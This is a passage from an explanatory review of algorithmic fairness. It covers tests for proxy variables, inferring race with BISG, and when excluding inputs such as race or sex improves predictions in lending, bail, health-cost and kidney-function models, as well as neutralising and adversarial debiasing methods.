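The last column shows why Sharma does not use the same threshold for every group. If the lender flagged an input only when at least 95 percent of the people in some range of its values belonged to one group, hardly any input could count as a proxy for a small minority.

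Looking at the most revealing range of an input's values also catches patterns that averages miss. In one simulation with 10,000 records, a group made up 20 percent of people but was concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the input's values. In the most revealing tenth, 86 percent of people belonged to the group, above the 83 percent threshold. The ordinary correlation was only 0.02, and ranking people by the input identified group members hardly better than guessing (AUC 0.52).

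Sharma then applied the test to the same census data that Datta and colleagues had used. It flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and private household work as a proxy for being female. It also flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for being Asian or a Pacific Islander.

For very small groups, though, a value flagged as a proxy may not predict membership well. Birth in the Dominican Republic counted as a proxy for the census category "other race". People born there were far more likely to belong to that category than people overall (20 percent compared with 0.8 percent), but most of them did not.

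The test can also pass an input that preserves much of the difference between groups. In the bank example, the groups were equal in size and 90 percent of people in the east belonged to group B. The address would pass because 90 percent is below the 95 percent threshold, even though a model using only the address kept 12.8 points of the 20-point gap between the groups. The phone input would pass for the same reason, but among people who have both an eastern address and the type of phone common in group B, almost 99 percent belong to the group. Sharma acknowledges that the test can miss such combinations because it examines one input at a time.

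The test also doesn't check whether a model uses the input, so in Tschantz's terms it measures only association. Sharma considers this an advantage. He rejects a Federal Reserve definition under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely through its link with the group, because the same input could then be a proxy in one model and not in another. But that dependence on the outcome distinguishes the sickle cell test from a ZIP code, and without it someone has to make exceptions by hand.

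The lender also chooses B, and Sharma suggests using as a reference point how strongly inputs that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, are linked with each group. This gives lenders a practical starting point, but it assumes that the industry was right to accept those inputs. The paper also proposes altering flagged inputs so that lenders don't have to delete them.

### Testing for race without knowing anyone's race

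All these tests require the excluded information. An inspector can't measure how well an address predicts race, or refit a model with race included, without knowing the race of at least some of the people in the data. If the law permits, a lender can leave race out of its model but keep it in a separate file for testing. But many lenders never collect it, so they have to infer it to run the tests.

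A common method in American lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant lives in a neighbourhood that contains 3 percent of the country's Black residents and 1 percent of its white residents. A Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live there, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black rises from 50 to 75 percent. A newer version adds first names.

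Datta and colleagues defend having an inspector guess people's race in order to stop a model from guessing it. Though this seems odd, they argue that the inspector uses the guess for a different purpose, and they compare the practice to search engines inferring a risk of suicide in order to show users where to get help.

The guesses are often wrong, and the errors tend to hide proxies. In an example from Sharma, the method assigns a 90 percent probability of belonging to a group to everyone who does belong and 10 percent to everyone who doesn't. In a range where 95 percent of people belong to the group, the average estimate is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86 percent. If the two groups are equal in size and B is 19, the range should just reach the threshold, but the estimates make it appear to fall well short. A missed proxy is harder to correct than a false alarm, because a person reviews only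 the inputs that the test flags and can dismiss any flagged by mistake.

Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to 86 percent to match. To do this, the lender needs a sample of people whose group it knows, to measure how far off the estimates are. It also has to assume that, among people of the same group, the errors are unrelated to the input under test.

That assumption fails for ZIP codes, because BISG uses addresses to estimate race. A white applicant in a mostly Black neighbourhood gets a higher estimated probability of being Black than a white applicant with the same surname elsewhere. The errors therefore vary with ZIP code, which makes the corrected threshold unreliable. To check ZIP codes, the best-known proxy for race, a lender would need to ask at least some of its applicants their race.

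## When does excluding an input make decisions better or worse?

Finding a proxy in a model does not settle whether to remove it, because removing it might make the decisions worse. Statisticians often recommend using every available input. They reason that the fitting procedure will give an input a weight close to zero if it carries no information about the outcome, so an extra input can improve a prediction but can't harm it.

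With few past cases, it can, because the procedure also picks up differences between groups that are due to chance. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, work out when a prediction is more accurate if it ignores group membership. For people who are otherwise alike, with equal numbers in each group, this happens when

true gap between the groups < 2σ / √n

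Here n is the number of past cases and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is 0.4 if 20 percent of borrowers default. With 400 past borrowers, a lender should ignore the group if the real gap is below 4 percentage points. With 40,000 borrowers the limit falls to 0.4 percentage points, so this exception hardly matters in large datasets. More data does not fix the problem caused by label bias.

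### When the label is biased

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that an extra input can make predictions worse even with unlimited data. Let Y be the outcome that matters, such as offending, and Y′ the label, such as arrest. X stands for the inputs that stay in the model and Z for the one in dispute. One model predicts the label from X and Z, and another predicts it from X alone. Their average squared errors in predicting the true outcome differ by

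error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ,Y|X)]

E means an average, Var measures how much something varies, and Cov is positive when two things tend to rise together. Ŷ is the prediction that uses Z. The difference between the two variance terms measures how much Z helps to predict the label, and it is never negative. So if Z changes the predictions at all, using it makes them worse whenever the average covariance in the last term is zero or negative. That happens when, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions are equally or less likely to have the true outcome.

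The condition is easier to apply if the model is linear in Z, meaning that one more unit of Z always adds the same amount c to the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. The model should then leave out Z if, among people with the same other inputs, Z is linked with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. It should also leave out Z if, among these people, Z has no link with the true outcome. The linearity assumption fails if, for example, an address adds more to the predicted risk of young defendants than of old ones. Comparing the two directions is then not enough, and the longer formula is needed.

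Excluding an input Z reduces error when its weights in a model fitted to the label and a model fitted to the true outcome have opposite signs, but it can also help when the signs match. In the linear case, including Z changes the mean squared error by c(c − 2b) times the variance of Z among people with the same other inputs, where c is Z's weight in the model fitted to the label and b is its weight in the model fitted to the true outcome. Exclusion therefore also helps when c has the same sign as b but is more than twice as large. Suppose an Eastside address should add three points to a bail score, but a model fitted to arrest records adds seven. Including the address overstates its effect by four points, while excluding it understates the effect by three.

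Purely random errors in the label do not cause this damage. For instance, typing mistakes in hospital bills make spending harder to predict, but if they are unrelated to any input, a model of spending still benefits from more inputs.

### What a clean record means in two districts

A small invented example shows how the directions can differ. Suppose 100 people live in Eastside and 100 in Westside. In each district, 50 people commit a crime every year and the other 50 never do. Police arrest 80 percent of offenders in Eastside each year but only 20 percent in Westside, and everyone they arrest is soon free again. A court wants to assess the risk posed by people who were not arrested last year.

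| People with no arrest last year | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 | 90 |
| Commit a crime this year | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
| Have an arrest this year | 8 (13%) | 8 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence in Eastside, because police there catch most offenders. Only 10 of the 60 Eastsiders with clean records are offenders, compared with 40 of the 90 Westsiders. But those 10 are much more likely to be caught this year than the 40 in Westside. A model fitted to arrests therefore gives Eastsiders with clean records a higher risk than Westsiders with clean records, 13 percent against 9, even though they are less likely to offend.

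If the model leaves out the district, it gives everyone with a clean record a risk of 11 percent. That is still far too low, since most offenders in Westside escape arrest, but the model no longer ranks the two districts in the wrong order. In a perfect model, an Eastside address would lower a person's estimated risk, but the court can't learn that from arrest records.

In this example, people in both districts offend equally often. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied the correlation between policing and offending. They set the effects of policing and offending on arrests, and the persistence of offending over time, all at 0.4. When the correlation was low, the model without neighbourhood predicted offending better. The equations in their 2023 preprint imply that neighbourhood is linked with arrests and offending in opposite directions only while the correlation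 is below about 0.09. But leaving neighbourhood out is still better up to about 0.38, because between those values a model trained on arrests gives it more than twice the weight it should have for predicting offending. So the address can be a harmful input even when police patrol a district more heavily partly because it has more crime.

### Simulated crimes and real patients

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They fitted one model with three inputs: age, number of earlier arrests, and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Another model left out the district. Both predicted new arrests, which were real. Nobody knows which of these people committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated offending with the formula

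Pr(new crime) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + earlier arrests/2 + ρ × district)

The function logit⁻¹ is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, and district is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 elsewhere. ρ measures the link between district and offending among people of the same age with the same record. Outside the heavily policed areas, a 30-year-old with two earlier arrests has a 43 percent chance of committing a new crime. Inside one, the chance is 31 percent if ρ is −0.5 and 55 percent if ρ is 0.5.

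Excluding the district made the model better at ranking offenders above non-offenders when ρ was negative, and worse when ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation shows which beliefs about crime would justify dropping the district, but it can't establish whether a county should drop it, because the real ρ is unknown.

Some indirect evidence comes from a study of Seattle, cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that drivers' chances of a ticket depended on the neighbourhood, even after accounting for how much they sped. Police mostly discover these offences themselves, whereas victims often report robberies and assaults, so the location of patrols may matter less for those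 crimes. This is one reason developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, a practice Corbett-Davies and Goel describe.

Health records offer a rare chance to check a model against something closer to the true outcome. Many American health systems give extra care to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to choose them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one such tool predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for their need for care. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients and were less likely to be chosen for extra care.

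Zanger-Tishler and colleagues revisited this problem using synthetic records, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They fitted two models to predict future spending. One used 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past spending. The other left those out and kept 128 inputs about current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places were available, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. The paper shows the differences only in graphs, without exact figures.

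The researchers removed all 22 inputs together, so the result doesn't show how much harm the race input did by itself. Past spending may well be the main cause, since it reflects the same unequal access to care as the label. The number of chronic diseases is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases.

A health system that has a better label should usually train on it, because doing so deals with the cause of the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares labels using a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups' records. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost, and not significantly different from zero when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

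Excluding an input is more useful when the only available label is biased. Even then, an institution may be able to find out the true outcome for a small sample of people, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show whether an input helps. For crime, where even that may be impossible, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend trying a wide range of assumptions and being especially careful with inputs that have no direct bearing on risk.

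### Women's risk of reoffending

If the label is sound, leaving out an informative input makes predictions worse. For example, the COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, did not take sex into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among people with a score of seven, more than 60 percent of men reoffended but fewer than half of women did. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and this two-point difference persisted across the scale.

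Suppose a court believes that preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's calculation, the threshold for detention is the cost divided by the benefit, so the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50 percent. If it uses a score that ignores sex and detains everyone who scores seven or more, it will jail women whose risk is below the threshold, but if it starts at eight, it will release men whose risk is above 60 percent. A score that used sex would avoid both mistakes, and the court could detain fewer people, especially women, without any increase in crime. Some judges already mentally discount women's scores. Wisconsin, whose Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in *State v. Loomis*, has separate tools for men and women.

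These reoffending rates also depend on what the authorities record. If police are more lenient with women, the records exaggerate the difference between the sexes. But in the linear case, leaving out sex would make predictions more accurate only if more than half of the recorded difference did not reflect behaviour. That seems unlikely for violent crime, because victims describe most of their attackers as men.

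A lender can even use exclusion to discriminate on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that wanted to turn away minority applicants could score people by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. Its scores could still be calibrated, because the average risk for each neighbourhood would be right. But the bank would refuse an applicant with a good income and a perfect credit history along with everyone else in the neighbourhood, and that applicant would benefit if the bank included those inputs.

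### Race in college admissions

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a concern for equity should change the thresholds and not the prediction. In 2018 they tested this idea on survey data about American students. They predicted how well students would do at college, with and without race as an input, and then simulated a college that wanted students who would do well and might also want a certain share of them to be Black. For any given share of Black students, the college got a class with better grades if its predictions used race.

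The college can fix the share of Black students whether or not the model uses race, but using race still helps because the same input can mean different things in different groups. Suppose an admission test is twice as informative as school marks for group A, but half as informative for group B, perhaps because few of its members get coaching for the test. A model that doesn't use group membership might give the test and the marks equal weight. It would then predict 70 both for an applicant from group B with 60 on the test and 80 in school marks, and for one with 80 on the test and 60 in school marks. With the right weights for their group, the predictions would be 73 and 67. A college that wants more students from group B therefore has no reason to prefer the model that gives both applicants the same prediction.

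However, the argument depends on the label being fair. If college teachers marked Black students down unfairly, a model that used race would predict the unfair marks more accurately, and the college would have the problem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe. The argument also doesn't persuade people who object to using race whatever the benefits. American colleges mostly can't follow the advice, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

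### When a biased person makes the final decision

Leaving group membership out of a score can make decisions worse if the person who reads the score knows the applicant's group. Suppose a loan officer believes that members of group B are 20 percentage points more likely to default than similar members of group A, when the real difference is five points. A score that ignores group membership gives similar applicants from both groups a 15 percent risk. The officer learns their average risk but nothing about the difference between the groups, and so still treats group B as 20 points riskier. A score that used group membership would show 12.5 percent for group A and 17.5 percent for group B, which is evidence that the officer's belief is wrong.

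Gillis and colleagues model this with an officer who combines prior beliefs with the score in a statistically correct way. In their simplest case, the final gap is

gap = w × real difference + (1 − w) × expected difference

The weight w is zero if the score ignores the group, and otherwise gets closer to one as the number of past cases grows. If w is 0.8, the gap in the example would be 8 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20).

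| | Score decides alone | Officer decides after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score ignores the group | 0 points | 20 points |
| Score uses the group | 5 points | 8 points |

The ban removes the gap when a computer decides but leaves all of it in place when the officer does. But the model assumes that the officer overestimates the difference between the groups and is willing to learn. An officer who was certain about group B would ignore the evidence. If the officer believed that the groups were equal, a score that used group membership would create a gap where there had been none.

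Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment with 1,241 participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average result of earlier test-takers. In three of the six conditions, that average combined men and women, and in the other three it covered only people of the test-taker's gender. Women had done better than men overall, but participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better. Among those who saw averages for each gender, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

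That result fits the model, but prejudice doesn't seem to explain it. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants given the combined averages rated them about equally. Separate averages led participants to rate women higher, which was more accurate but widened the gap. The participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to test results for each gender. Gillis and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary, and guessing strangers' marks for a small reward is very different from granting a loan. Still, the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study were in a similar position to the loan officer, since they saw each defendant's race next to a score that didn't use it.

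### Removing race from the kidney equations

American medicine has tried excluding race from estimates of kidney function nationwide. Doctors assess kidney disease by how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. This is hard to measure directly, so they usually estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes from muscle. A widely used equation from 1999 also raised the estimate by 21 percent if the patient was Black. A later equation raised it by 16 percent, and a version that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, raised it by 8 percent.

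The 1999 study justified the increase on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a misconception. The increase mattered most for transplants. Patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimate falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 after a 16 percent increase, and had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

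In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. Its developers had not simply deleted the 16 percent but fitted the whole equation again, so everybody's estimates changed. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. These are the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

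| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation with the increase deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

By this measure, the new equation is no more accurate than the old one. Its typical error for Black patients is about the same size as before but in the opposite direction, and its typical error for everyone else is larger. Label bias doesn't explain why exclusion might be right here, because researchers fitted both equations to measured kidney function.

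The case for removing race from the equation that estimates kidney function depends partly on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, and Black Americans have disproportionately high rates of kidney failure. But it may also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose that the patient's kidneys could handle. With race removed, patients of other races may look healthier than they are and see a specialist later. Many doctors also objected to using race at all, since it is a social category that the equation reduced to a yes-or-no question.

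Better measurements reduce the need to include race, as the smaller increase in the cystatin version shows, but they may not equalise access. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports research on how much waiting time patients gain before they need dialysis. Racial differences remained with the race-free equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin, but not with the one that uses creatinine alone. Elaine Ku, one of the researchers, cautioned that other studies need to confirm this. Kidney disease may progress faster in Black patients, in which case an equation that is equally accurate for everyone would still give them less time on the list before dialysis.

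### Who gained after 2021?

The new equation did not change much by itself. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a 2024 study by Marika Cusick and colleagues of more than 547,000 adult patients at Stanford. They found no change in how often patients were referred to or saw kidney specialists. Cusick points out that doctors don't rely on the equation's estimate alone.

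Transplant rules had a clearer effect because they contain a fixed threshold. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes these rules for the United States, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. From January 2023, it gave transplant centres a year to identify Black patients on their lists who had been delayed by the old equations and apply for their lost waiting time.

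HealthDay (2026) summarises a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates, 31 percent of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate then slowly declined, as it did for other candidates. The study compared trends before and after the policy, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the rise.

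Extra waiting time moves a patient up the queue and others down. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 other candidates, because there were more than twice as many of them. The study found no significant change in the others' transplant rate. Khazanchi cautioned that this may be because more kidneys became available (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). Other patients may therefore have received fewer transplants than they would have without the policy.

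The remedy also missed many of the people it was for. Obayemi and colleagues followed it at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 Black patients were potentially eligible:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying test results on file | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney. To qualify, a patient needed an old blood test that gave a result above 20 under the equation with race and at or below 20 under the equation without it. People who first learned of their disease when they needed emergency dialysis often had no such test. The policy therefore did the most for Black patients who had already had regular care, and Khazanchi worries that it may have widened some other inequalities.

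Five years after the recommendation, health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for doctors to use race-free estimates in medication decisions as well, where an error in either direction can do harm. A growing number of medical specialties have moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), though dozens of such tools remain. The kidney results are a poor guide to the effects of removing race from these other tools, because each has its own label and threshold, and raising an estimate may help patients with one tool and hurt them with another.

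### Conditions that decide the matter

In the table, "better" and "worse" refer to the accuracy of predictions about the outcome that matters, unless the entry mentions something else.

| Situation | Effect of leaving the input out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many past cases, a sound label, and an input that adds information | Worse | Sex in a reoffending score, if records reflect behaviour |
| Label errors that are purely random | Worse, if the input adds information | Hospital bills with typing mistakes |
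| Few past cases and a small real difference | Better | 400 borrowers and a gap below 4 points |
| A label that reverses the input's link with the true outcome, or more than doubles it (linear model) | Better | District, when arrests stand in for crimes |
| A final decision by someone who knows the group and overestimates the difference | A wider gap between groups than if the score had used the input | The loan officer |
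| A true outcome that nobody can observe, and no agreement on how the label departs from it | Impossible to judge from the data | District in the felony records |
| Errors that help in one decision and harm in another | Depends on the decision | Race in the kidney equations |

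## How can a model be trained so that a forbidden input has no influence?

Deleting an input usually doesn't remove all of its influence, because other inputs take over part of its weight. Neutralising the input prevents this but leaves in place any differences between groups in the permitted inputs. People who also object to those differences need a stronger method that makes the inputs or the scores statistically independent of the forbidden input.

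To neutralise an input, the builders fit a model with the forbidden input Z present alongside a permitted input X:

y = a + bX + cZ

They then score everyone as if they had the average value of Z, written Z̄:

score = a + bX + cZ̄

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for models that set prices or determine eligibility. They tried it on data from an American system that selects unemployed workers for help finding a job. They say it can eliminate proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning every contentious input.

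In the bank example, 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B defaulted, and the address made no difference within either group. With X = 1 for the east and Z = 1 for group B, the fitted model has a = 10, b = 0 and c = 20. Half of all borrowers belong to group B, so everyone's score is 10 + 0 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 percent. When the bank only deleted the group column, people in the east scored 28 percent and people in the west scored 12 percent.

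The group does not influence the weight b because c already accounts for the difference between the groups. b therefore measures only how outcomes differ between people in the same group who have different addresses. Without Z in the model, b would also include part of c.

The groups' average scores can still differ, by b times the difference in their average X. Suppose that within each group, the default rate is five percentage points higher in the east than in the west. Group A's rate is 10 percent in the west and 15 percent in the east, and group B's is 30 percent in the west and 35 percent in the east.

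| | West | East | Average gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual defaults | 12% | 33% | 24 points |
| Score with group deleted | 12% | 33% | 16.8 points |
| Score with group neutralised | 20% | 25% | 4 points |

The neutralised score keeps the five points for an eastern address, and more of group B lives in the east. If those five points exist only because the bank records late payments more strictly there, neutralising doesn't help, since the bias is in the label.

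The neutralised score is also badly calibrated, because it assigns a 25 percent risk to people in the east, 33 percent of whom default. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, acknowledge that every method for preventing proxy effects, including their own, gives up calibration.

They offer a different argument for neutralising, based on how a model ranks people. They require that people who match on every permitted input get the same score, and that the model never reverse the order in which the most accurate unrestricted model would rank two people from the same group. Deletion can break the second rule. If income predicts default and the address does not, adding 16 points for an eastern address can put an easterner behind a poorer westerner from the same group.

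Ghili and colleagues prove that, for models such as logistic regression, the most accurate yes-or-no rule that meets both requirements comes from training with the forbidden input and then setting it to the same value for everyone. The builders may then have to move the threshold. The proof assumes that the permitted inputs combine in the same way for both groups. This fails in the college example, where test results were more informative for group A and school marks for group B. In group B, an applicant with 60 on the test and 80 in school marks should rank above one with 80 on the test and 60 in school marks, but in group A the order should be the opposite. A score that ignores the group must either tie these two applicants or rank them in the wrong order for one of the groups.

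### Two procedures for New York bail cases

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied neutralising to bail and compared it with a procedure they call "minorities-as-whites", which fits the model to white defendants only and then uses its weights for everyone. An invented example with 50 Black and 50 white defendants shows how the procedures differ. In it, 80 percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants have a criminal record. The table gives the predicted risk of missing court.

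| Score | Points added by a record | White average | Black average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 54 | 20% | 80% |
| Race deleted | 71 | 32% | 67% |
| Race neutralised | 54 | 37% | 64% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 67 | 20% | 53% |

Fitting the model to white defendants gives Black defendants the lowest scores, but the gap between the groups is wider than after neutralising. Yang and Dobbie suggest using this procedure when police bias distorts the records of Black defendants more than those of white defendants, because the weights then come from the more reliable records. But the score still counts a Black defendant's own record in full, including any arrests that resulted from biased policing. Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic way to correct such errors in the inputs.

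Yang and Dobbie tested both procedures on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The defendants were Black and white men whom judges had released before trial. Sixteen percent of the Black defendants and 10 percent of the white ones missed a court date. Every input they tried, including age, current charge and earlier missed hearings, was correlated with race. Among men who were alike on all these inputs, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court.

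They then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest scores:

| Score | Black share of those released, if half are released | Missed court | Black share, if 70% are released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% | 69.0% | 10.13% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% | 71.8% | 10.20% |
| Race neutralised | 70.4% | 8.40% | 72.2% | 10.23% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% | 71.8% | 10.29% |

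Yang and Dobbie conclude that their procedures substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained compared with the usual practice of deleting race, but the table supports a more modest claim. When half the defendants are released, deleting race raises the Black share by 5.9 points and neutralising adds only 0.9 more. At a release rate of 70 percent, fitting to white defendants does no better than deleting race.

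Their estimate that neutralising would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants also looks about double what it should be. It matches 0.92 percent of all 379,048 defendants in their data who had a bail hearing, but the percentage applies only to the half who would be released, which gives about 1,700. The same correction reduces the number of extra missed court dates from the 76 they report to about 38.

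The benefit and the downside may both be small because the model was weak. Even with race included, its inputs explained only 4.5 percent of the variation in missed court dates. The simulation also can't show what would happen if a city released people whom judges had detained, because nobody observed how those people would have behaved.

### Is it legal to use race in order to remove it?

Neutralising race requires a government or company to use race while building the model. Yang and Dobbie argue that this should be legal in the United States because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids treating people differently by race, and a neutralised score gives the same result to people who differ only in race. They add that courts do not apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to every official use of race. For example, courts have allowed the census to ask about race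 and the police to use it when describing a suspect. Other scholars compare neutralising race to the audits employers already carry out to check for discrimination.

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz list the method among the possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but they are less comfortable with it. In a passage that Yang and Dobbie quote, they say that "in a very real sense, the process explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination.

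Someone whose score gets worse could make that objection in court. In the invented example, a person with no criminal record has a predicted risk of 11 percent if the builders delete race and 20 percent if they neutralise it. Seven in ten white defendants have no record, and one of them could argue that his score rose because the builders took race into account. Yang and Dobbie could answer that 11 percent was too low, because the model with race deleted had used a clean record as a sign of being white.

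Fitting the model only to white defendants is harder to defend. Yang and Dobbie say that race is never the sole criterion at any step of either procedure, but in this step the builders choose cases by race alone. When they wrote in 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody using either procedure, so courts had had little chance to rule on them.

Their case for neutralising weakens further with machine learning. Talia Gillis, whose mortgage simulation appeared earlier, objected that some fitting methods automatically select which inputs to use. One such method included race for some samples of borrowers but not for others, so the neutralised scores would depend on chance. Yang and Dobbie reply that builders can subtract the part of every other input that race predicts before fitting the model.

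This is a different procedure, however. In the invented example, 80 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants have a record, so having one would count as 0.2 (1 − 0.8) for a Black defendant and 0.7 (1 − 0.3) for a white defendant. The groups' average scores would be equal, but a Black defendant with a record would score 61 percent and a white defendant with a record 88 percent. The court would also need to know each defendant's race to calculate the score. That undermines the main legal argument for neutralising, which is that race plays no part in scoring an individual.

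### Making the inputs independent of the group

A score is statistically independent of Z if its whole distribution is the same in every group, so an observer can't learn anything about someone's group from their score. In the bank example with the five-point effect of address, a score based on address alone would have to give everyone the same risk, 22.5 percent, to meet this standard.

Johndrow and Lum (2017) define a fair prediction in this way in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*. They argue that the definition suits predictions of rearrest because nobody knows exactly how far label bias in arrest records exaggerates racial differences in offending. They therefore think it most reasonable to treat all races as equally likely to reoffend. They accept that this assumes arrests are a fair measure within each race.

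Their method changes the inputs before anyone fits a model. For a numerical input x, the new value is

x̃ = F⁻¹(F_z(x))

F_z(x) is the person's rank within their own group, and F⁻¹ gives the value at the same rank in the whole population. Suppose the median number of arrests is four for Black defendants and three for all defendants. A Black defendant with four arrests then gets a new value of three. A white defendant with four arrests might have more arrests than 80 percent of white defendants, so he gets the value at that rank among all defendants, which might be six. The method changes each value only as much as needed to make the distributions match.

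Adjusting each input separately is not enough. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people live in the east and half in the west, and half have a contract phone. In group A all the contract phones belong to people in the east, and in group B they all belong to people in the west. Neither input alone gives any information about a person's group, but together they identify it with certainty. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the inputs in sequence, ranking each person on the next input among people with the same group and similar values for the inputs already adjusted. If the adjustments are exact, any model that uses only the new inputs will produce scores independent of the group.

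Johndrow and Lum tested the method on data from Broward County, Florida, predicting rearrest within two years from seven inputs, mostly about criminal history. Deleting race still left very different distributions of predicted risk for different races. After the adjustment, the distributions were nearly identical, and they report only a slight loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy against rearrest, the label they consider biased, so part of that loss may not be real.

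The guarantee depends on estimating the distributions well, which is difficult when groups are small or there are many inputs. The method also gives people with identical records different inputs if they belong to different groups, so it fails the anti-classification test. Yang and Dobbie warn that setting different thresholds by race could conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling in the New Haven firefighters' case, and this method would carry the same risk.

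If the groups differ in risk, making the scores independent of group hides the difference. This can even hurt a group that faces discrimination. Ghili and colleagues describe cases where a minority outperforms everyone else despite a bias against it. Neutralising removes the bias and lets the minority stay ahead, but independence would remove its lead.

### Adversarial training and linear erasure

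Adversarial training aims to make the scores independent without changing the inputs beforehand. Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell described a version of it in 2018. The builders train one model to predict the outcome and another, the adversary, to guess each person's group from the first model's scores. They adjust the first model to minimise

prediction error − λ × adversary's error

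while the adversary keeps improving its guesses. The number λ sets how much accuracy the builders will give up to make the group harder to guess. When training ends they discard the adversary, and scoring a new person requires only the permitted inputs.

If the best possible adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' overall sizes, the scores are independent of the group. In practice, the builders know only that the adversary they trained has failed. An adversary that can fit only a straight line, for instance, will miss a group whose scores cluster in the middle of the range. Training the two models against each other may also never converge. Builders can check the result by training a new, more flexible model to guess the group from the finished model's scores.

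Equalizing average scores can also disadvantage people who are unusual for their group. The model doesn't use group membership when it scores someone, so it may raise group B's average by giving higher scores for permitted inputs that are common in group B. This helps anyone with those inputs, including members of group A, but not members of group B who lack them.

Linear concept erasure changes the inputs so that no weighted sum of them helps to predict the group. The builders first find the best weighted-sum guess of each person's group, G, using all the permitted inputs. They then replace each input x with

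x̃ = x − k(G − Ḡ)

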